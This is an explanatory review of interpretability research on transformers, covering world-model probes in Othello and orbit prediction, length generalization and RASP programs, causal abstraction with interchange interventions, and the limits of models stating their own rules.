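A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to merge different boards that allowed the same next moves. Merging these boards doesn't make their next-move predictions worse, because they can use all the moves played so far again at the following step.

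The result is compatible with the success of linear probes, which show that a model represents the board but not that it will use that representation when learning from 100 examples. Learning to predict moves did help with some new questions. When trained to tell whether black or white had more discs, the transformer pretrained to predict moves was 96 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch.

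### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

The best-known use of the method concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other motion:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

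The researchers then trained the model further to predict forces, using the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the program was applied to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

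These formulas summarize the model's wrong answers and are not necessarily laws that it computes internally. The comparison also gave the simple method an advantage, because a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data partly allowed for this, and the formula was still wrong for systems of two bodies with similar masses. So the model could predict orbits very accurately without favouring Newton's law when it learned about forces.

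### Can design choices turn Kepler into Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues investigated why the forces had not emerged and identified three design choices that mattered.

The first was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike to the network than distant ones, so it has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model's embeddings and found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an *R*² of only about 0.86. A model that places positions inaccurately will struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces. In a simpler test with waves, they found that

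1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^−1.15 × *V*^1.33

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up as the model predicts each position from the last, and the predicted orbit may send the planet into the sun or far away from it. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from imperfect ones. With suitable noise, models that used numbers predicted better than those that used bins, at every amount of data tested.

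These two changes still didn't produce a precise representation of force. The deciding factor was how many past positions the model could see:

| Past positions available | Fit for forces (*R*²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it has to work out how gravity bends the path. A standard approximation for a short time step Δ*t* is

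next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

In the units that Liu and colleagues used, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in a time step of 0.2. If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (0.960, 0.397) in the next step. Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 × (0.980, 0.199), or about (0.039, 0.008), so it arrives at (0.921, 0.389), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

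The models with longer contexts made better long-range predictions but represented forces less precisely. Choosing the model with the most accurate orbits would therefore have meant choosing a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. The Keplerian model does track something real about the system, but an ellipse alone doesn't show how the orbit would change if the sun became heavier.

The new results partly explain the earlier failure but don't overturn it. They show that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, and that the original choice of tokens made this harder. But Liu and colleagues succeeded by limiting the model to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their simulated sun also had the same mass in every system. In the earlier data its mass varied, and a model can't infer an unknown mass from two positions. Finally, their evidence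 for forces comes from linear probes. Unlike the inductive bias probe, these don't test whether the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

### Do large language models have world models?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network that accurately predicts text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world that the text describes. Mitchell concluded in February 2025 that strong evidence for such models was still lacking. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its moves, but compares its many local rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions using circles upon circles. She suspects that people form more abstract models partly because they can't remember huge numbers of special rules.

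In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They found that the models learned similar features of the board, and they consider this much stronger evidence that predicting moves leads a model to represent the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network, but similar features could still come from similar collections of heuristics.

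Experiments on small networks trained on one kind of sequence cannot settle the question for large language models, whichever side they support. Quanta Magazine calls the taxi model a large language model, but it was trained only on Manhattan routes. A chatbot is trained on maps, physics textbooks and explanations of Newton's law, so it could acquire a world model in ways that the taxi and planet models could not. It also has to handle far more subjects, and may have a good model of one but only rules of thumb for another.

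The taxi study directly tested large language models once, with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. It answered consistently for only 21 percent of the situations tested, even though it could reason in writing. This is evidence that GPT-4 used an inconsistent method on a very simple problem, but it is now an old model.

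The planet study also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated solar systems. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt labeled the forces only as "outcomes", so the models had to recognize that Newton's law applied before they could use it.

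## Does success on longer inputs show that a network has learned an algorithm?

Someone who has only memorized the sums of all two-digit numbers can't add three-digit ones, but someone who adds column by column can, because the steps are the same for every column. Longer inputs are therefore a convenient test of what a network has learned. Researchers train the network on short inputs, test it on longer ones, and call success *length generalization*. An algorithm should still work on the longer inputs, whereas a memorized table has no entries for them and rules of thumb that work on short inputs may fail.

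A transformer can in principle pass a test on longer inputs, because its attention heads can compare five words or five hundred using the same weights. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step as often as a long input might require. To predict where transformers will succeed, researchers needed a way to describe the procedures that suit them.

### A programming language for transformers

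*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Select* compares every pair of positions in the input and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as an attention head matches queries with keys. *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head averages the values at the positions it attends to. The remaining operations change each position separately, like the feed-forward network in each layer. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

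A RASP program can sort a list of numbers in three steps:

1. Each position marks all the smaller numbers in the list. If two numbers are equal, the earlier one counts as smaller.
2. Each position counts the numbers it has marked. The count is the place where its own number belongs.
3. Each place marks the number that belongs there and copies it.

Here is the program's work on the list 7, 3, 9, 4:

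| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| How many numbers are smaller | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Output | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Two numbers in the list are smaller than 7, so 7 goes to place 2, counting from 0 as RASP does. The steps are the same for a list of any length.

A trained network may use a different method from this program. The program needs two layers, but the one-layer transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained also sorted lists with about 99 percent accuracy. They seem to have relied on the lists containing only 100 different symbols. One attention head can measure how often each symbol occurs, and the network can then use those frequencies to compute which symbol belongs at each position.

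### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training examples. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations such as arithmetic on positions. Under this *RASP-Generalization Conjecture*, a transformer should generalize to longer inputs if a RASP-L program works at every length and the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

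One of their tasks was counting from one number to another, so that given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can write the first number, then repeatedly add one to the last number written until it reaches the second. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models didn't generalize at all, perhaps because they could learn when to stop without checking the second number.

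Transformers also generalized to longer lists when they had to sort a list, find its most common symbol, or copy a list in which no symbol repeats. To copy such a list, a model can find its last written symbol in the original list and write the symbol that follows it. This method fails when the list contains only *a* and *b*, because the last letter written occurs in many places. The model then has to track exact positions, and the transformers failed on longer lists.

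They also failed at addition and at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A person can solve parity by reading the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This takes one step per digit, but a transformer must answer after a fixed number of layers. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to write down the running answer after each 1, most of those trained on strings of more than 35 digits succeeded on strings of 50. Written intermediate steps like these are called a *chain of thought*.

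For addition, the researchers put a letter before each digit to mark its column. With these letters, models could add longer random numbers than those in training, but they failed when there was a carry in every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Random sums rarely have long chains of carries, so a model can usually find each digit of the answer by looking at only a few columns. The models had therefore used a partial rule to add the longer random numbers. They could handle long chains if they wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, or if their training included carry chains of every length.

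### From a conjecture to a theorem

Zhou and colleagues claimed only that the existence of the RASP-L program helps predict whether a trained transformer will generalize, not that the transformer contains the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions this link for large models. It argues that such a network, with random initial weights, mixes many computations together, so a task isn't easy to learn just because a short program can solve it.

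In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language that counts symbols and compares the counts. They assumed an idealized training process that fits all the short inputs perfectly and favours simple networks. If a C-RASP program solves the task, this process eventually finds a network that also works on inputs twice as long as those in training. They also proved that this guarantee doesn't extend to adding numbers of any length or copying arbitrary strings.

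Their experiments used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

The theorem guarantees success only when the training inputs are long enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general method can calculate the required length, although a bound exists for a restricted class of programs. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (August 2026), Yang, Veseli and colleagues found a test for whether any given regular language, the kind that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, has a C-RASP program. Two of their languages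 differ only slightly, with strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* in one and from *ab* and *aabb* in the other, but transformers generalized much better on one than on the other.

### Turning a trained network into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to extract programs from trained weights to find out whether transformers that generalize contain short programs. They applied it to small transformers with one to four layers, each trained on a single task.

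They first translate the whole network into a version of RASP. In the first layer, each activation is the sum of a code for the word and a code for its position. So when an attention head compares two activations, its score splits into four parts: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. Each part becomes a line of the program, and the later layers split in the same way.

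The translation is exact only under the assumption that a fixed rescaling would give nearly the same results as *layer normalization*, a step that rescales each activation according to how spread out its numbers are. The researchers train the fixed scale to imitate the original network and then check how well it does.

The resulting programs can be very long. The program for a one-layer network that finds the most common symbol had 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer network that does the same task had 16,201,616. The researchers therefore use causal pruning, which replaces parts of the program with constants wherever this hardly changes the output. Pruning reduced each program to three lines.

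Finally, they try to replace the learned numbers in each remaining line with a simple operation from a list, such as "select the positions where the two symbols are equal". If nothing on the list fits, they examine the line's inputs and outputs themselves. They count the extraction as successful if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs up to length 150. This measures agreement with the network, even where the network is wrong.

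Some of the extracted programs are easy to describe:

| Task | What the extracted program does |
|---|---|
| Find the most common symbol | Measures each symbol's share of the input and picks the largest |
| Copy a list without repeats | Finds the last symbol written in the original list and writes the one after it |
| Sort numbers | Attends to numbers larger than the last one written, favouring the smallest, and writes the one with the most weight |
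| Check brackets nested up to four deep | Compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker |

Attention computes averages, so the bracket program has to turn each symbol's share of the input into a count. It does this with the marker at the start of every input, which occurs only once. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The share of opening brackets is 1/4 larger than the share of closing ones. This difference equals the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the marker's share, which means that fewer than four brackets are open. This rule works at any length, but the marker's share shrinks as the input grows, so a real network would eventually be unable to compute the differences precisely enough.

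### How closely do readable programs and generalization go together?

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks. On eight of them, at least one network generalized, and the researchers could extract a program for all eight. On the other three (addition, parity and copying with repeats), no network generalized and extraction failed. On formal languages, extraction succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that generalized and for none of the three that didn't.

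This is the most direct evidence that generalizing transformers often run simple programs, because the researchers derived the programs from the weights and tested them by intervention. But the five failures on languages show that a program can't always be extracted this way from a network that generalizes. In those networks, the fixed rescaling changed the predictions too much.

A short program can also accurately describe a network that makes mistakes on longer inputs. The researchers retrained networks for each of the eight tasks from ten random starting points. On a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the most common digit in each, none of the ten networks reached 90 percent accuracy on the longest inputs, but two still yielded programs.

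The 90 percent test may be part of the difficulty with networks that fail. Their answers can be erratic on inputs longer than those in training, and a program has to reproduce those answers too. The researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and required a match only on the short inputs. Three of the six then passed the pruning stage. The other three remained too complex even on the short inputs.

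### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Even when a short program can do a task, networks may not all learn it equally well. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (October 2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Each layer had one attention head, and the networks received no position codes. They wrote the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they had to find the next larger number.

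All of the networks learned to sort random lists of 16 items perfectly. The researchers then switched off the attention head in the second layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, and the researchers call their solution *single-stage*. The accuracy of the others fell to almost zero, and the researchers call their solution *two-stage*. Switching off the head in the first layer broke every network. Two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but single-stage networks did not.

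The networks differed only in their random initial weights. In one set, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-stage solution. All 100 learned it when the researchers made the second layer's initial weights 30 percent larger, and none did when they made the first layer's initial weights 20 percent larger.

### Why the single-stage networks fail

The single-stage networks fail on lists of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in random order, even though these lists are no longer than the ones in training. Their attention head gives most weight to the next larger number but also some to others nearby. The rest of the network has to choose between them, which is harder when the numbers are close together.

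Longer lists contain more close numbers. For *K* different numbers chosen at random from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1)

If *N* is 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 must contain every number, so every gap is 1. A network can therefore fail on long lists because it handles small gaps poorly, a weakness that rarely shows up on short lists.

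In the two-stage networks, the first layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. In most of these networks, the first layer alone could find the next number when the gap was 1. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each head to attend to a chosen number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. Redirecting the second head nearly always worked. Redirecting the first head's direct contribution to the output sometimes worked at small gaps, but almost never at gaps of 20 or more.

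The first layer also seems to help the second by giving it an upper limit, which leaves only a few candidates to compare instead of the whole list. When the last number written was 250, the researchers made the first head attend to various larger numbers. The second head then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen number. As the researchers raised this limit, the number the second head attended to most also rose, but levelled off at about 300.

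This advantage could matter more as lists grow. On lists eight times as long as those used in training, the first head in two-stage networks gave noticeable weight to an average of 3.1 numbers, compared with 8.7 in single-stage networks.

### When the simpler solution generalizes better

The researchers found the same two kinds of solution when they trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, but this time the single-stage networks generalized better. The two-stage networks had trouble with lists in which many numbers were close to the smallest, and such lists become more common as length increases. They did better than the single-stage networks on some lists with repeated numbers, but this didn't make up for that weakness.

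Repeated numbers can be difficult because attention weights have to add up to 1. Each position's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its score. If the second-smallest number occurs *n* times, the smallest number gets more weight than all these copies together only if its score is more than log *n* higher than theirs. The difference has to be more than about 0.7 for two copies and about 3 for 20.

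On a third task, giving change with the largest possible coins, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the difference was less clear. So neither the simpler nor the more complex solution always generalizes better. How well a solution works on longer inputs depends on which inputs it handles badly and whether they become more common with length.

The results also complicate the RASP conjecture. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so the conjecture correctly predicts that transformers can learn to sort longer lists, but it doesn't predict which transformers will. The single-stage networks also look for the next larger number, so they may follow much the same rule with too little precision, rather than an entirely different rule. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks perform one task using different calculations.

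### Other reasons for success and failure

When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads instead of one, the networks sorted long lists well even with a single-stage solution. Networks with only one layer and two heads did too. So the single-stage networks' earlier failure doesn't show that sorting longer lists requires two stages, since more capacity within a layer was enough to prevent it.

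Position codes can also cause failures. Many transformers learn a separate code for each position, so a network trained on 50 positions has no trained code for the 51st. It could have learned the right steps and still fail because it lacks usable information about where the later symbols are. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by placing the training examples at random points in a longer text, which trained all the codes.

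A fixed number of layers is another obstacle. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers do better on addition, parity and copying with repeats if they apply the same layers more times to longer problems. A standard transformer can therefore fail on these tasks even if training can teach a network the repeated step.

Success is also hard to interpret, because a rule can be good enough for the test without being fully general. One of the 17 formal languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that it has no C-RASP program, and their transformers failed on longer strings. But a one-layer network that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained two years later scored 100 percent on strings of up to 150 symbols. It may use a method outside the theory, or it may check only the last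 few symbols, which would be enough if the test strings rarely ended in long runs of 2s. Testing it on strings that end in a hundred 2s would help to distinguish these explanations.

A better test therefore varies length and difficulty separately, as the researchers did with long carry chains and lists of consecutive numbers. If a network can sort 16 widely spaced numbers but not 16 consecutive ones, it has trouble with small gaps. If it can sort short lists with any spacing but fails on long ones, the problem is more likely to be length.

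All of these networks were small, and each learned a single task with exact rules. A large language model learns many tasks from varied text, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe the whole model. They suggest that it might contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found attention heads in language models that continue a repeated sequence the same way the extracted copying program does. The team has not yet tried to extract such programs from a language model.

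## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

An algorithm is a series of steps, so a network that implements one should match its steps as well as its answers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues could check this in small transformers because they derived their programs from the weights. With larger models, researchers usually propose an algorithm first and then look for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. The result depends on what they accept as a correspondence, and philosophers noticed decades ago that under a loose enough standard, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program.

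### Can a stone add?

On one early theory, a physical system runs a computation if we can pair its states with the states of the computation in the right order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked theories like this. Suppose a calculator passes through three internal states as it adds 2 and 3, while a stone warming in the sun passes through 20, 21 and 22 degrees. If we pair the three temperatures with the calculator's three states in order, then on this theory the stone has also added 2 and 3. This is called a triviality argument because we learn nothing about calculators from a theory that counts the stone as one.

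The pairing works only because it covers just what actually happened, not what the stone would have done with 2 + 4. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter condition: the system must have a separate part for each part of the computation, and its parts must affect one another as the computation's parts do. Geiger and colleagues make this condition precise with *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm.

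### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*. Researchers first write the algorithm as a graph, with arrows from *a* and *b* to a partial sum *s*, and from *s* and *c* to the answer. They then choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold *s* and perform an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base problem, such as (2 + 3) + 4 = 9.
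2. Run both on a source problem, such as (6 + 1) + 5 = 12. Record the algorithm's partial sum, 7, and the activation of the chosen part of the network.
3. Run both on the base problem again, but replace the algorithm's partial sum with 7 and the chosen part's activation with the recorded one.
4. Compare the answers. The algorithm now gives 7 + 4 = 11, so the network should too.

This is activation patching with an explicit algorithm to predict the new answer. Other answers would suggest that the chosen part holds something else:

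| What the chosen part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| *a* only | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of problems. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Even 100 percent accuracy doesn't show that the part has added *a* and *b*. If it held them separately, the network would still produce 11, because the swap would bring over both the 6 and the 1. The definition allows this because the mapping can assign every pair of numbers to its sum. The mapping then does the addition, and the network may not do it until later. To find out whether the part holds the sum, researchers can check whether it has the same activation for 6 + 1 as for 3 + 4.

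### Finding a variable spread over several neurons

A network may spread the partial sum across neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons hold *s* + 2*c* and *s* − 2*c*, where *s* is the partial sum and *c* is the number still to be added. The next layer adds three quarters of the first to one quarter of the second, which gives *s* + *c*. The neurons hold 13 and −3 for the base problem, giving the correct answer, 9, and 17 and −3 for the source problem. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives 12, and doing the same for the second gives 9. Neither swap gives 11, the sum of the source's *s* and the base's *c*, so neither neuron seems to hold the partial sum.

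The same two numbers can also be described by *s*, half their sum, and *c*, a quarter of their difference. The pair (*s*, *c*) is (5, 4) for the base problem and (7, 5) for the source problem. Replacing only the base problem's *s* with the source value gives (7, 4), which corresponds to neuron values of 15 and −1, and the next layer then produces 11. The network therefore already represented the variable, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

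*Distributed alignment search* looks for such angles automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable between two inputs, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to reduce the error, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. Researchers decide beforehand how many coordinates the variable may occupy.

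Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. For example, "circle circle, star star" counts as a match, but "circle circle, star moon" does not. One possible algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in individual neurons or groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the activations.

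### When the mapping does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the mapping to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit, it is possible to match any network to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts.
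- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with some room left over.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input produces a different activation, a mapping can treat activations as labels for inputs. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's output from those labels and select an activation that makes the network produce the same output. A network that adds three numbers would then implement both (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*), however it actually adds them. Chalmers's condition no longer blocks the triviality argument, because the network now matches the algorithm under interventions too.

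The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and used it on Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named.

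The learned mappings reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to two small models that never learned the task, though less accurately after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

The complexity a mapping needed was more informative than its accuracy. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task around training step 3,000. A mapping with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to find. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured rotations but could not justify the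 intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

The *non-linear representation dilemma* concerns which mappings researchers should allow between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If they allow only linear mappings, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can use an activation's direction to store a symbol and the activation's size to store the symbol's position. But if researchers allow any mapping, even a perfect score isn't evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large language model that required a non-linear mapping, but most of the research they cite looked only for linear mappings.

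### A carry that the model hardly uses

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable in Llama3.1-8B that records whether a two-digit sum has a carry. Moving its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations, they found no variable that worked this way. They did find one with a slightly more flexible linear mapping, but concluded that the mapping had joined two unrelated directions.

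A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in the activation, *d*, is 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for the rest, but the model never uses it. Another number, *t*, is normally 0, and the model adds it to the answer. A mapping can describe the same activation by *d* and

*v* = *t* − 5*d*

For 27 + 64, *d* is 1 and *t* is 0, so *v* is −5. The swap changes *d* to −1 and leaves *v* unchanged. Converting back gives *t* = *v* + 5*d* = −10, and the answer falls from 91 to 81. The intervention produces the predicted answer even though *d* plays no part in the model's own addition.

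When the researchers removed the two directions from Llama3.1-8B, its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the directions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. Llama3.1-8B may still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly.

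Sutter and colleagues also invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1B, a linear mapping made the subject's gender appear to control the verb. The model doesn't follow this rule, so the apparent link between gender and verb came from the mapping.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one algorithm may perfectly match even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search through the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether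 only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

The researchers tested two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest, and could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logical operations in about 536 different ways on average. Of the other small networks they tested, fewer than 2 percent had only one mapping, and none had only one interpretation of its circuits.

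XOR probably allows so many explanations partly because it has only four possible inputs on which they could differ. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. But larger networks had more, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. We can't list every explanation of a large language model this way, so we don't know how serious the problem is there.

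### Is control enough?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. We can still use a contrived mapping to find which activations to change to get the effect of changing a variable in the algorithm, so it gives us control over the network, at least in principle. But they argue that a true claim of implementation can be a poor explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a mapping tailored to known inputs doesn't help with that.

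Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, we would conclude that her ability was narrower than we thought.

Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. A mapping they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not been trained on. It had apparently learned about particular names, much as a flexible probe can memorize particular words. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how well a model would do on changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency is Turkish lira.

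Testing on new inputs does not catch every false match. The mapping for the carry also worked on sums the researchers had left out of its training, presumably because the two directions behaved the same way on those sums. The researchers had to remove the directions to find that the model hardly needed them.

Researchers could also restrict mappings in advance or count their complexity against the explanation. McCoy and colleagues restricted them in DISCOVER, which allows only one kind of formula. If complexity counts against an explanation, a rotation that scores 95 percent might be better evidence than an eight-layer network that scores 100. But researchers haven't agreed on how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, and those who debated the same question about probes never settled it. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. *The Dead Salmons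 of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

### What to ask of a claim

Since no single score can establish that a network implements an algorithm, a reader of such a claim should look for several kinds of evidence:

1. **A rival hypothesis.** The researchers should name another algorithm that gives the same answers, such as *a* + (*b* + *c*), and say why they reject it. If several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

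2. **Interventions that separate the rivals.** The swap described earlier gives 11 on one hypothesis and 8 on the other. Researchers should also disturb the parts of the network that their explanation leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than 30 measures on systems with known explanations, including a transformer compiled from a program and a 1970s computer processor. Interchange intervention accuracy missed some wrong explanations. A new measure that also disturbed the left-out parts detected all the types of error they tested. Rare errors require more tests. If an explanation is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

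3. **A simple mapping.** Even the new measure can't rule out a contrived mapping by itself. The researchers should report how flexible their mapping was and how well simpler ones did. They should also test it on names, numbers or formats that they did not use to find it.

4. **Untrained and failing models as controls.** In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Researchers can run a similar check by applying their method to networks with random weights, partly trained copies and models that fail the task. If these score as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence of anything the model learned. Twenty random networks can be enough for a basic statistical test. If the trained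 model were no different from them, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest.

5. **A correct prediction of errors.** Suppose a network that adds three numbers represents 8 + 9 as 16. If it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, its answer to (8 + 9) + *c* should be one too low whatever *c* is, and moving that partial sum into (2 + 3) + 4 should give 20 instead of 21. The researchers should make such predictions before they see the errors. Afterwards, they could make any algorithm fit by adding an exception for each mistake.

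## Can a model state the rules it uses?

Asking a model which rule it uses would be easier than searching for the rule in its activations, but its answer may be unreliable, because even people often can't describe the rules they follow. Psychologists call knowledge *explicit* if a person can report it, and *implicit* if it guides their behaviour but they can't put it into words. The classic evidence for implicit knowledge comes from artificial grammar learning, which Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. People studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They did better than chance but could not state the rules.

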